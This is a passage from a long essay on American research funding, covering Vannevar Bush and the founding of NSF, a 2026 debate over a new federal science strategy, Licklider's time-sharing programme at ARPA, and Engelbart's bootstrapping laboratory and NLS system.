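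Bush's own plan was simpler than the bill, but it also let the members appoint the director and keep their outside jobs. It would have barred them only from taking pay from profit-making institutions that received money through their part of the foundation, so a professor at a university with several grants could have served.

Bush thought his proposed foundation would still answer to elected government. One of the principles in his report was that it must be responsible to the president and Congress. According to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, he testified in 1947 that it should be "fully responsible to the people", meaning Congress, though many contemporaries and historians have seen him as wanting to insulate science from politics. Bush seems to have meant that the foundation should submit to audits, reports and annual budgets, whereas Truman wanted to choose its director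 and hold that person responsible.

Truman largely won. Under the act that created the National Science Foundation, the president would appoint the director. Truman signed the act on May 10, 1950, and announced it that morning from the back of a train in Pocatello, Idaho. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), he said there had never been significant disagreement about the objective, only about the means. That overstated the agreement, since where the money should go had also been in dispute.

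The five-year argument also left the foundation much smaller than Bush had planned. He had proposed a budget of $33.5 million for the first year, rising to $122.5 million in the fifth. NSF's first budget was $225,000, according to a chronology from the National Science Foundation. By then other agencies had taken on much of the research that Bush wanted in one agency, with the Navy paying for some of it, the National Institutes of Health for medicine and the Atomic Energy Commission for nuclear science. *Should the Endless Frontier of Federal Science be Expanded?* (2021) concludes that Bush's formula mostly worked even so, because federal support for academic science grew enormously. Having several agencies also meant that scientists could seek money from more than one, and that each agency could work differently. ARPA, which came later, let Licklider choose a goal for computing and fund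 people to pursue it.

### From results to users

Bush wrote that some small companies "never receive any of the benefits" of research. He passed on a suggestion for "research clinics" where businesspeople could get help in using new findings, and said it deserved further study. He also gave the foundation the job of improving the transition from research to practical use in industry. That job came last in a list of fifteen functions, and none of the five divisions he planned had it as a main task.

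Bush's peacetime plan had no counterpart to OSRD's transition and field service offices. He relied on companies to do the work of those offices, and companies do it when they expect to make money. The memex had no large buyer like the military, which bought penicillin.

NSF has since changed course. In a foreword to the 75th anniversary edition of Bush's report, France Córdova, then the agency's director, describes university-industry partnerships since 1973, engineering research centres, and a more recent programme to help scientists start companies. These programmes help move research into companies, but NSF still mostly leaves it to others to teach customers how to use the products.

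### The argument applied to AI

AI companies do much of the leading research in their field and can sell the results almost at once, nearly the reverse of what Bush expected. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from a corporate laboratory, as the transistor had, and Kratsios presents both as evidence that industry does fundamental work. The transformer's central technique is attention, which lets a model weigh how relevant each word in a text is to the others. But attention goes back to a 2014 paper on machine translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who were then at universities. They had a use in mind, so Stokes's chart describes their work better than Bush's line does. The history of AI supports Bush's view that companies draw on knowledge from universities, but not his view that this knowledge must come from research without practical aims.

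Bush's second premise fits frontier AI poorly, since companies are paying for it. He thought public money would be needed for, among other things, research whose equipment cost more than private institutions could afford. Kratsios writes that in some fields private investment is now far larger than federal agencies can match, while universities struggle to build at the necessary scale.

Even so, Bush's reasoning helps predict what companies will neglect. They pay for AI research because customers pay for AI. They have less reason to fund studies they can't sell than to build the next model. Such studies might follow schoolchildren for ten years to see how chatbots affect their learning, or find out why a model's advice confuses people who read poorly. Companies may still fund some of this work to protect their reputations or satisfy regulators.

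AI companies fit neither side of the 1947 argument over who should direct research. Their researchers work within priorities that executives set, which is not the "free play of free intellects" that Bush wanted. The public can't hold those executives to account in the way Truman wanted to hold NSF's director to account. Truman's complaint about private citizens controlling national policy applies only partly, because the companies mostly spend their investors' money. It applies more to programmes such as the Genesis Mission, in which the government pays for research that uses the companies' products.

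Bush's last premise, that public benefit follows, looks strongest when judged by speed, since a company can add a new model to an app people already use. But the company can earn money from the app without finding out whether its users are better off.

### The 2026 dispute

Pressure to replace Bush's settlement was building before the White House acted. In *Comments to OSTP Regarding Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank, urged scientists to move beyond his linear model and align research with national interests, given competition from China. It submitted the comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs.

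Kratsios's strategy, *Science: A New Golden Age*, came out on July 21, 2026. It is modelled on Bush's report, including an opening letter in which the president sets questions for his adviser. Kratsios accepts Bush's principle that the government must support basic research. But he rejects the old division of labour, in which universities discover and industry applies, and writes that the linear model "no longer holds". He instead uses Stokes's framework to describe a loop in which engineering problems raise scientific questions and the answers suggest new engineering.

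Much of the strategy is about how agencies award money. Kratsios wants faster grants, some longer ones, and "golden tickets" that let a single reviewer champion an unconventional proposal. He would fund more teams outside universities, support large projects with national goals, and expand the Genesis Mission. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents the strategy as the first comprehensive rethinking of American science since Bush. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* finds that it brings together ideas already circulating among people who study how science works.

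Kratsios's main evidence that change is urgent is a slowdown in discovery. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has fallen about eightyfold since 1950, after inflation. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Donovan considers the evidence for a general slowdown weak. He adds that any slowdown is happening in a system where the private sector already provides about three of every four research dollars. Companies also do much of the research on drugs and chips, so Kratsios's figures may show that discovery is getting harder, but they are poor evidence that federal grants to universities are the cause.

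Donovan also argues that the linear model never described what the government did. In the late 1960s, when federal research spending peaked, most of it went to developing things like rockets. In the government's own laboratories today, 74% of the work is experimental development and less than 10% is basic research. Kratsios partly concedes this when he calls the model "a simplification even then". If the model was mainly a way of explaining science policy to the public, abandoning it need not change much, because the decisions that matter are how much money to spend and who gets it.

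Most of the criticism has been about those decisions. Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report* notes that the strategy appeared while the administration was trying to cut the 2027 science budget, which needs Congress's approval. Democrats say the strategy masks damage to American science, according to *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science* (Riddle, 2026). Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the National Institutes of Health, said he thought officials were "trying to turn it into a venture capital model". Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who sat on NSF's governing board until the administration dissolved it, said the plan underinvests in fundamental research, expert review and the scientific workforce. Eos, a science news magazine, quotes both men.

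The strategy also has supporters. City Journal, a conservative magazine, welcomes the new kinds of grant, the units that would test which grants work, and the larger role for industry. Testing funding methods is probably the least controversial of these proposals and would be useful under any budget.

The strategy's summary makes four recommendations for bettering the lives of all Americans. They cover practical training, careers in science, apprenticeships and regional industry, and would help people who make new technology or want to. As in Bush's report, people who only use it get less attention.

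In SCSP's December 5 letter, Ylli Bajraktari makes the most direct claim that Bush's settlement has ended. Bajraktari gives Bush's premise as "government funds, universities discover and industry applies" and declares it "gone" because industry now holds the frontier tools, AI is changing how people make discoveries, and the United States has a rival of comparable strength. The letter is the third in a series in which SCSP calls for new missions for old institutions, so SCSP has a stake in finding Bush's settlement out of date.

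Bajraktari is right about the division of labour, at least in AI. But Bush argued for public money because companies would neglect research they could not sell, and none of the three reasons addresses that problem. Competition from China could even strengthen his case, since he warned that a country relying on others for basic science would fall behind in trade. Companies that own the best tools can do more of the research themselves, but they still have to decide whether a study with no customer is worth the computing time.

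## Funding led by a researcher: Licklider at ARPA

Bush wanted scientists to choose their own problems, and the National Science Foundation still largely works that way, with researchers proposing projects and other researchers judging them. ARPA worked differently. President Eisenhower created it early in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. He wanted an agency outside the Army, Navy and Air Force to coordinate high-risk military research and balance the services' competing claims to space and missile work, according to *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001). ARPA had no laboratories, so, like OSRD, it paid universities and companies to do the work. Much more than OSRD, it let a single official decide which work to pay for.

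### The programme director

A programme director is an official with technical knowledge who chooses a research goal and picks the people to fund. ARPA calls this job programme manager, but in the 1960s the manager's superior, the head of an office, mostly chose the goals. Gilliam (2025) points out in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* that many admirers of the agency miss this. The early heads of the computing office each set a direction, and many of the managers under them carried it out with wide freedom over how. Licklider began with no managers under him, so he did both jobs.

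A peer-review panel can weed out poor work, but its members do not have to ask whether the winning projects serve a common goal. A programme director starts with the goal and looks for people to pursue it. The director can fund two teams to try rival methods, or back somebody a panel would find too odd. The drawback is that the programme neglects whatever its director overlooks.

A programme director's job also differs from running a laboratory. Engelbart hired his staff and could direct their daily work, whereas a programme director has only money and persuasion, and must rely on people who have other employers and their own plans. The director also leaves fairly soon. Licklider planned to spend one year at ARPA and stayed for two.

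### Man-computer symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) set out the goal he later took to ARPA. In biology, symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close dependence. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva lives and feeds inside the tree. He hoped that people and computers would soon work together as closely.

In 1960, a computer user had to think a problem through, foresee every alternative and hand over a finished program. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander frames the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, and produces a sheet of paper 20 feet long, covered with numbers, but by then the battle is over. Scientists could wait longer, but many of their problems were hard to state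 in advance and would have been easier to solve by trial and error.

Licklider's evidence came from a log of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as thinking, and found that he spent about 85% of that time getting into a position to think. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took him several hours to convert the figures to a common measure, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed by how often he chose what to attempt by whether he could manage the clerical work.

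The log had only one subject, which Licklider admitted was an inadequate sample. Record-keeping took so much time that he recorded less detail than he had planned. The 85% is therefore a rough figure for one psychologist over a few months. His argument, though, depends only on the weaker claim that much technical work is searching, calculating and plotting, which a machine could do faster.

In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare events that nobody had programmed for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and answer questions. It would also make simple recommendations, but only in a secondary role.

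The partnership Licklider described between people and computers is close to what Engelbart called augmentation two years later, but Licklider thought it would probably be temporary. To avoid a quarrel with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much military thinking unaided before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. The study group's date was decades too early. Licklider's range was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong, but this also made it of little use for planning. He did not need a date to justify the research, because he expected the years of partnership, however many there were, to be the most creative in human history.

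Licklider also expected that a large computer would have to divide its time among many users, because it was too fast and too expensive to sit waiting while one person thought. This technique, called time-sharing, lets each person use the machine as if alone. He thought that within 10 or 15 years a "thinking center" might combine such a computer with the functions of a library. Telecommunication lines would join the centres to one another and to individual users, who would split the cost of the enormous memories and elaborate programs. He had sketched much of this in 1957, in an unpublished paper that reworked the Air Force's air-defence network as a system for scientists.

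### A brief for command and control

ARPA hired Licklider to work on command and control, the systems through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for improvements to these systems. ARPA took on the research that June and commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit adviser to the Pentagon. The study's ultimate goal was an automated system, but it warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do. It recommended research on programming, communication between people and machines, reliable hardware, and basic questions such as how to recognise patterns and make decisions. It did not mention time-sharing.

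In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider describes how he was recruited to ARPA. He and a colleague from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory went to see Jack Ruina, the agency's director. Licklider told Ruina and Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon official, that command and control was essentially about people interacting with computers, since nobody could write a program in the middle of a battle, and both officials agreed. Fubini persuaded the two visitors that one of them had to take the job, and they tossed a coin for it. Once in the post, Licklider said "interactive computing" at every opportunity, until the Secretary of Defense's staff, who had thought he was running a command and control office, began to share his view.

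Licklider seems to have believed the military argument, and Russell quotes him calling the officers "good guys", but he kept the argument general. He told Aspray and Norberg that he felt little pressure to make a military case, and that he would have had to be specific if he had stayed longer. CRA, a North American association for computing research, describes the office as selecting programmes to solve bottlenecks in command and control. This is a fair account of the office's official purpose, but it leaves out how much Licklider, its first director, chose which bottlenecks counted according to his own interests.

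The office became known as the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Licklider remembered a budget of about $14 million, of which $7 million or $9 million was already committed to one contractor. Russell puts the 1963 budget at about $12 million, less than 5% of ARPA's total. Either sum was large for computing research, though small for the Pentagon. Ruina was busy with missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, and Licklider later told him that his supervision had been "a kind of benign neglect".

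Before 1960, the government provided roughly three-quarters of all funding for computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Separate agencies spent this money on their own purposes, such as designing nuclear weapons or tracking bombers, with no common plan. Licklider had a plan for his money, though he had less of it than those agencies combined.

### How Licklider spent the money

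Licklider thought a research group needed at least about $300,000 a year to achieve anything, because it had to have a computer and people to keep it running. He wanted at least one group to have well over a million. At those sizes, he could fund about ten laboratories. He preferred several to be near each other, because he had seen in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that nobody knew whether to believe a result from an isolated group. He hoped to create similar clusters around Los Angeles or San Francisco. He also wanted to commit money quickly, and for three years at a time, so that nobody could easily undo the programme after he left.

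Licklider needed to find researchers to fund, but a colleague warned him that a government employee could not write people's proposals for them and could only respond to suggestions. So he toured universities offering large computers that had been built for the Air Force's air-defence system and that the service no longer wanted. He asked whether anyone would like one and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the conversations led to proposals from MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and UCLA. When an able researcher could not write a convincing proposal, Licklider sometimes practically wrote it himself.

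Licklider looked for talented people first and projects second. Years earlier, when hiring psychologists, he had used a rule that anyone who scored 85 or better on a test of verbal analogies was worth hiring. He couldn't reasonably give professors an intelligence test, so he relied on reputation, talks he had heard at conferences, and recommendations from people he trusted.

People who heard that he had money also came to him, mostly with ideas he thought irrelevant or poor. He had his deputy, a charming Air Force colonel named Cleven, hear them out, and Cleven found something worthwhile in perhaps one visit out of 30 or 40. Licklider turned down some work he thought was good. One visitor had a promising mathematical technique, but Licklider could not tell whether it was original, so he sent the man to officials with money for mathematics. He also avoided funding his former employer, Bolt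 Beranek and Newman, and one of its founders complained to ARPA.

ARPA issued orders, and agents such as the Office of Naval Research wrote the contracts and collected the progress reports. Licklider thought his tiny office could not have worked without this arrangement. He recalled one award going from concept to contract in two weeks. An administrator who joined in 1965 claimed that ARPA could have an idea in the morning and have a researcher working under a letter of intent by four o'clock the next day.

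Eight of the first nine organisations on Licklider's 1963 list had some connection with time-sharing. He remembered only three groups with contracts to build time-sharing systems, so many of the eight were probably users or contributors. Four of the nine, Carnegie Institute of Technology, Stanford, MIT and the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, California, had money for artificial intelligence. Licklider hoped that this research would make computers easier to work with, which fitted the rest of his plan.

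### The contract he inherited and the one he designed

The contract that Licklider inherited was with the System Development Corporation (SDC), whose staff were studying command and control with batch processing, in which users hand in a job and come back later for the printout. SDC had one of the unwanted air-defence computers, and Licklider hated to see it used for batch processing. He trimmed SDC's budget a little. More usefully, he paid a small firm run by Edward Fredkin, a programmer he admired, to bring the Cambridge way of working to California. He also backed Jules Schwartz, an SDC programmer, in converting the machine to time-sharing.

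SDC's time-sharing system was running by June 1963. In *A General-Purpose Time-Sharing System*, Schwartz and two SDC colleagues acknowledge ideas from MIT and from Bolt Beranek and Newman, and stress that the system could run essentially any kind of program. Licklider later admitted that he had been "cheating a little bit", because SDC's staff had every right to a vision of their own. He came close to running a laboratory from a distance, and it worked partly because he had found someone at SDC who enjoyed the task.

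Licklider's first new award was a contract with MIT for Project MAC, a large programme of work on interactive computing. Robert Fano, an MIT engineer he knew well, wrote the proposal, which Licklider knew many people in the Pentagon would read. Licklider asked for time-sharing, interactive use, and the principle that computers were as much for communication as for calculation. He insisted on a summer study that would bring in people from across the industry. He also wanted MIT staff to spend time helping other contractors, but kept that out of the written proposal.

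MIT chose most of the individual projects. MIT called the effort a project rather than a laboratory because much of the work would take place in existing laboratories. Licklider still had firm favourites, including artificial intelligence, graphics and a program that modelled protein molecules on a screen. He wanted examples that would make interactive computing concrete to people who had never seen it.

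The results reached the market fairly directly. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), the shared minicomputers that dominated sales in the 1970s and early 1980s used research from Project MAC and from an earlier MIT system that the National Science Foundation had helped pay for. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that two years was too short to start and finish anything, so he had bought into projects already under way and sped them up. He said there was "nothing I can point to with pride" and call his own.

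### The Intergalactic Computer Network

The contractors had to talk to each other for their separate contracts to produce a common system. Licklider brought them together often, sometimes late into the night over drinks, and told them that the programme's future would depend on what they suggested. In April 1963 he had to postpone one of these meetings, in Palo Alto, and dictated a long memo explaining what he hoped to discuss. He addressed it to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network".

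Most of *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting* (Licklider, 1963) is about compatibility. Licklider worried that each centre would invent its own programming languages, its own commands and even its own symbol for the contents of a memory location. He asked his contractors to show one another their plans before finalising them. He wanted everyone to see all the projects "on one blackboard", so that people could notice where a shared convention would help, but he did not want rigid rules.

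He explained the need by describing an imaginary user much like himself. The user, a psychologist at SDC, retrieves data from a listening experiment and wants to fit curves to it. He has no good program for drawing the graph, so he searches the network and finds one on a disc at Berkeley. It is in a different language from his own programs, but he wants to use it anyway and doesn't much care which computer does the work. When he has finished, he files his new program under a name that breaks the network's conventions, and he hopes the system will flag the error.

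Licklider's network would have had at least four large computers and six or eight small ones. He put off connecting them because he expected the time-sharing projects to take all his money and attention, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. He also told Aspray and Norberg that it was hard enough just to get the computers to run.

In the memo, Licklider was unusually frank about how the programme was meant to serve the Pentagon. He wrote that the military needed solutions to most of the problems his contractors would face. He hoped the contractors would benefit enough themselves to cooperate in solving these problems, and ARPA could deal separately with any that only the military had. The plan depended on the needs of researchers and the military overlapping for long enough.

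### What time-sharing cost

Licklider admired interactive graphics, but when he had to choose at ARPA, he leaned toward time-sharing. The two conflicted in the early 1960s because a shared machine could answer typed commands from many people but could not give each of them the continuous processing that a good display required. Wesley Clark, who designed computers at Lincoln Laboratory and had introduced Licklider to them, opposed time-sharing at MIT for this reason. Licklider's choices fit poorly with popular histories, which often credit him with starting the kind of computing that most people now use, with a screen that responds at once.

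The choice set back Engelbart's group at SRI. He had asked for a local computer and a workstation with a display. Licklider funded the work but told him to connect the display to SDC's shared machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away. That machine's time-sharing system was not yet ready. Engelbart remembered his first year under the arrangement as very unproductive for his group's goals.

Licklider publicly defended time-sharing on grounds of cost, since it let a single programmer use a powerful machine economically. This argument was weaker for the armed forces than for universities. He had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems and that computers were getting cheaper anyway. His idea of a thinking centre better explains his support for time-sharing. He wanted users to share information and programs as well as processing time, which required a common machine.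 The founding study had listed communication between people and computers, but Licklider added time-sharing himself and gave it priority.

ARPA hired Licklider for his judgement, so the arrangement was working as intended when he directed Engelbart's choice of equipment. The risk was that his judgement could be wrong. Licklider knew more about interactive computing than almost anyone in government, and he still directed Engelbart, one of his best researchers, to the wrong equipment. Engelbart had no panel to appeal to, and few other sponsors had as much money.

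Time-sharing did not depend on ARPA alone. By 1965 most computer manufacturers had announced their own time-sharing systems. Some of the simpler commercial ones were in use while ARPA's contractors were still struggling with large and complicated designs.

### The directors who followed

Licklider thought the best thing he did at ARPA might have been choosing his successor, Ivan Sutherland, who had written a celebrated drawing program at MIT. Sutherland was then a second lieutenant, so ARPA had to arrange for colonels not to report to him. He moved the office toward graphics and disagreed with Licklider about where computing was heading. Sutherland argued that if a machine could one day prove theorems by itself, a laboratory that helped mathematicians prove them would be useless.

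Sutherland inherited a terminal that had arrived in Licklider's last days at the Pentagon, connected to computers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in California. Officers kept coming to try it. He had to move it into a room with space for one person, because an admiral would not touch the keyboard while junior officers were watching, for fear of showing that he did not know what to do.

Robert Taylor, who took over in 1966, started the ARPANET, the network that Licklider had put off. He needed about 20 minutes to get a million dollars from Charles Herzfeld, then ARPA's director. He had more trouble getting Lawrence Roberts, the engineer he wanted to run the project, to leave Lincoln Laboratory, so he had Herzfeld remind the laboratory's director that the Defense Department provided 51% of its funds. Taylor called this blackmail. Roberts soon put similar pressure on the universities, which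 did not want outsiders on their computers. He told them that ARPA would buy them no new machines until they had used up what the network offered. Russell reports that many changed their minds once they found they could read each other's papers.

So the consensus people remember from these years rested partly on one office paying for most of the group's work. The circle was also small, and all of IPTO's first four heads had ties to Lincoln Laboratory before they joined ARPA. Gilliam notes that departments outside the favoured group complained that the office had overlooked them. Senator Kilgore had made a similar complaint about OSRD. When Aspray asked why universities with large computer centres, such as Wayne State and Georgia Tech, did not seem to have received money, Licklider answered that most such centres ran batch processing and held little promise for his purposes.

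Information also moved unevenly through the circle. Licklider knew the work of Paul Baran, a RAND engineer who had worked out a way to send messages across a network in small blocks. *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016) records him saying that he realised only very late that others in ARPA's network group did not know of it.

### Military relevance and open competition

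IPTO's freedom depended on light scrutiny from Congress and the Pentagon. One administrator recalled that before 1970 there was "no concern with relevance". That year, with the Vietnam War unpopular and military spending under suspicion, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which tried to keep the Defense Department out of basic research. Congress repealed it within the year, but officials had understood what Congress wanted. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

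The damage to computing was smaller than the alarm suggests. Roberts, who ran the office by then, said he had to produce more paperwork and add development projects to balance the research. He also said DARPA found extra money for the applied work and did not cut his budget for basic research. But the agency's funding fell steadily after inflation from 1970 to 1976, so it had less money and flexibility when Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974.

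George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975, during Licklider's second term. He thought the agency had drifted too far toward pure science, and mocked it as "NSF West". He required every programme to answer six questions, including what the limits of current technology were, what the likely applications were and how to measure intermediate success. The questions were reasonable, and Licklider could probably have answered most of them in 1962. But "who will use this, and when?" would have been awkward for him, because he liked to argue that whatever was good for computing would be good for the military. The shift away from basic research was not permanent. Robert Kahn agreed to head IPTO in 1979 on condition that DARPA put more money into basic computing research, and by 1982 the office had $82 million.

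The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 changed the job more deeply. Officials had to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids. They also had to limit the contact with possible contractors that Licklider had used to find people and shape their proposals. Researchers who had once discussed their plans together were now legally competitors.

People who had known the old system disliked the new one. Paul Losleben, a programme manager, said that he had twice his former budget and was accomplishing less. Ronald Ohlander, whose budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, complained less strongly, mainly about having to hire more staff. Managers also adapted. One invented a loosely worded call for proposals that let them explore ideas with the research community within the rules. DARPA still uses a later version of it, the Broad Agency Announcement.

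Gilliam takes most of this testimony from interviews with former staff and contractors, who had benefited from the informal system. The researchers it passed over appear much less often. The account is persuasive about speed. The engineers who built the ARPANET's switching equipment had it running on site nine months after winning the contract. They won it in open competition, which weakens the case that competition by itself was the problem. The limits on conversation probably did more harm than competition.

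### Strategic Computing

The new rules came during the Strategic Computing programme, the agency's most ambitious computing effort of the 1980s. Kahn believed that useful artificial intelligence needed computers about a thousand times more powerful, and he saw three ways to get them: better chips, new software for later machines, and parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. He expected most from the parallel machines but funded all three. An office with one strong director could fund them all even when its managers doubted some of them.

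DARPA tied the research to military products meant to show its worth. These included an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, systems to help naval commanders manage a battle, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot that would drive itself on reconnaissance. Most of the officers and officials who ran these projects had not come up with the ideas for them, but they were free to decide how to carry them out.

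The land vehicle project went badly. The Army had shown little interest in it, but IPTO's staff were sure that soldiers would want the vehicle once they saw it move. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed DARPA for exact intermediate targets and then met them with as little new technology as it could. Many university researchers cared more about interesting computer vision methods than about making the vehicle work, and their programs often failed when engineers put them into a real machine. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first phase, and Carnegie Mellon University, whose robotics group liked building whole systems, continued the work.

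Gilliam, drawing on a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, thinks the contracting rules made this worse. Under the old system, Ohlander would have talked to the researchers early on, learned what each wanted and matched them carefully. Now he could only write cooperation into their contracts and hope they followed through. This explanation is plausible, but Gilliam also names two other trends that would have hurt the project under any rules. Universities were moving away from applied contracts, and companies were losing interest in long-range research.

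The vehicle had suffered from having no eager customer. The Air Force did want the pilot's assistant and offered to take part, but the manager who ran the project thought the pressure to give the Air Force an early prototype forced the team to build a less advanced system than its research was promising. OSRD had avoided some of these problems because its laboratories followed radar through production and sent scientists into the field with it.

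### Judging the model

Russell calls the $10 million to $15 million a year that went into interactive computing one of the best investment decisions in American history. He may well be right, but he does not compare it with any other use of the money. No study of IPTO matches Gross and Sampat's work on OSRD, which compared places with more and less wartime money and checked their earlier trends. Such a study would be hard to do because there were only a few large awards, and Licklider gave them to the strongest groups he could find, which might have led the field anyway.

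The National Research Council considers it difficult, "if not impossible", to put a number on the benefits of federal computing research. Results are often ideas or trained people, and products may follow decades later. Some failed projects teach useful lessons too. The Council does offer measures of how the field grew:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| University departments of computer science and engineering | 6 in 1965 | 148 in 1995 |
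| Graduate students in computer science | 257 in 1966 | 11,500 in 1995 |
| Doctorates awarded each year | 19 in 1966 | More than 900 in 1995 |

Federal agencies have paid for roughly 70% of university research in computer science since 1973, so it is reasonable to credit them with much of the growth in research training. But IPTO was only one of those agencies, and demand from industry would have drawn students anyway. Because the figures count specialists, they support Licklider's own claim, that he "found a lot of bright people" and helped them become a community, better than they support any claim about the public.

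Governments have nevertheless copied the model. The United States has ARPA-E for energy research, and Britain has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose programmes include work on AI. The "golden tickets" in Kratsios's science strategy borrow only the programme director's power to back a project on their own authority, without the duty to make several projects fit together.

Gilliam finds that throughout its history DARPA has had technically able people with the authority to act, and a clear customer. The director's freedom is easier to copy than the customer. DARPA can sometimes ask an armed service to promise, before a project starts, that it will take over the funding if the research succeeds. ARPA-E and ARIA have no armed service to make that promise, so their directors have to look for a buyer as well as researchers. Licklider never had to look for a buyer, because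 the Pentagon was already paying, and companies such as IBM later spent their own money turning time-sharing into a product.

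## A laboratory that worked with its own tools: Engelbart at SRI

Licklider and his successors funded Engelbart for more than ten years, but Engelbart had his own plan for getting research into use. Licklider paid many laboratories and hoped their work would fit together. Engelbart wanted one laboratory to build computer tools, do all its own work with them, and use what it learned to build better ones. Other people would get the tools later. He called this strategy bootstrapping, after the phrase "lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps".

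### A person and their tools as one system

The strategy came from Engelbart's 1962 report, which divided the means of augmentation into artifacts, language, methodology and training. He treated a person together with all four as one system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. Changing one part could alter what the others were good for, so he thought researchers had to study and redesign them together.

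He illustrated this with an imaginary writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that hides a code in the ink of every character. When the writer runs a pencil-like stylus along a printed line, the machine types a copy. At first this only saves some retyping. But a writer who can copy old passages so easily can also put down thoughts in any order and arrange them afterwards. Keeping special files of notes, once too much trouble, becomes practical, and those files let the writer manage more complicated ways of working. The machine was a crude word processor, and Engelbart expected most of its value to come from the new habits it made possible.

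Engelbart thought the market would bring this change slowly. Companies would sell equipment only slightly different from the old, people would adjust a little at a time, and demand for bolder machines would build gradually. He thought a laboratory could move faster by changing tools and habits together, and that competitive people would want the equipment once they saw the results.

Engelbart also had a grander theory, which Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, traces to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Whorf argued that language shapes how people see the world. Engelbart added that the means people use to handle symbols, such as a pencil or a computer, affect both their language and their capacity for thought. This theory is much harder to test than the claim about the writing machine, and the laboratory's plan did not depend on it.

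### Why the builders went first

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers and gave nine reasons. Programmers can work alone on realistic problems without much reference material. Programs have an exact form, so a computer can help with them more easily. Programmers already deal with computers, so new methods would seem less strange to them. Their work is also easier to judge than that of most people who solve hard problems, because anyone can ask of a program, "Does it actually work?" His last reason, the basis of bootstrapping, was that the laboratory would have to write programs constantly, so a tool that helped programmers would speed up its own research.

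Engelbart had previously favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but in the report he proposed a looser approach. A group of four to six people would develop tools for their own programming, and should get good at "the kind that you find you have to do in your research." They would build rough versions quickly and start using them. Engelbart expected any real gain to be obvious without fine measurement. If nobody could see one after a year or so, the group should use more scientific methods.

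Working with their own tools let the researchers move faster, but it gave them weaker evidence that a stranger could use the system. People who build a system know how it works, forgive its faults and want it to succeed. Engelbart partly allowed for this. He planned that, once the approach had proved itself, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another designed systems for outside users, with staff to study what those users needed. He suspected that by then acceptance of the new techniques might be "the most critical problem of all".

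### NLS

The laboratory started badly. Licklider's first grant tied it to a distant shared computer, although Engelbart's report had advised against spending time on time-sharing at that stage. In a memoir introduced by his former colleague Charles Irby in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart credits Robert Taylor's unexpected offer of NASA money with saving the programme from extinction. The group's small on-site computer cost well over $100,000 and read paper tape. If it crashed, somebody had to reload the program and then the user's last saved work from tape.

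Taylor also funded a comparison of devices for pointing at things on a screen. Christina Engelbart writes that her father had thought of the mouse several years earlier and contributed a few simple sketches, and that the engineer Bill English built it and ran the tests. The mouse beat the light pen and the joystick. Barnes reports that the group also tried controls worked by the knee or the head, but people's muscles cramped.

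By 1968 the laboratory had its own time-sharing computer, which served twelve screens and no outside users. It ran the oN-Line System, or NLS. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described the system just as this version was starting to work. Every text in NLS was an outline. Each paragraph had a number giving its place, such as 3E4, and could link to other paragraphs. A reader could choose to see only the top levels of the outline, the first line of each paragraph, or paragraphs containing certain words. To delete a word, the user typed D and then W and pointed to the word with the mouse.

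The other hand could rest on a set of five keys, which the user pressed in combinations, like chords on a piano, to type letters. Engelbart and English thought the keys became worth using after about five hours of practice. They also found that nearly everyone disliked reading numbered outlines at first but came to prefer them. However, the people they could watch most closely were their own staff, and they wrote that "the research group is also the subject group in the experiment."

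The staff's work on NLS's own commands shows how one cycle of bootstrapping ran:

1. At first the staff designed a command by drawing a chart of each action the user took and each response on the screen.
2. They wanted to revise their designs with the editing tools they had built, so they invented a written notation for the same information and laid it out as an NLS outline.
3. They wrote a program that translated such an outline into working commands.
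4. After that, a programmer who wanted a command to behave differently could often just edit the outline in NLS and run the translator.

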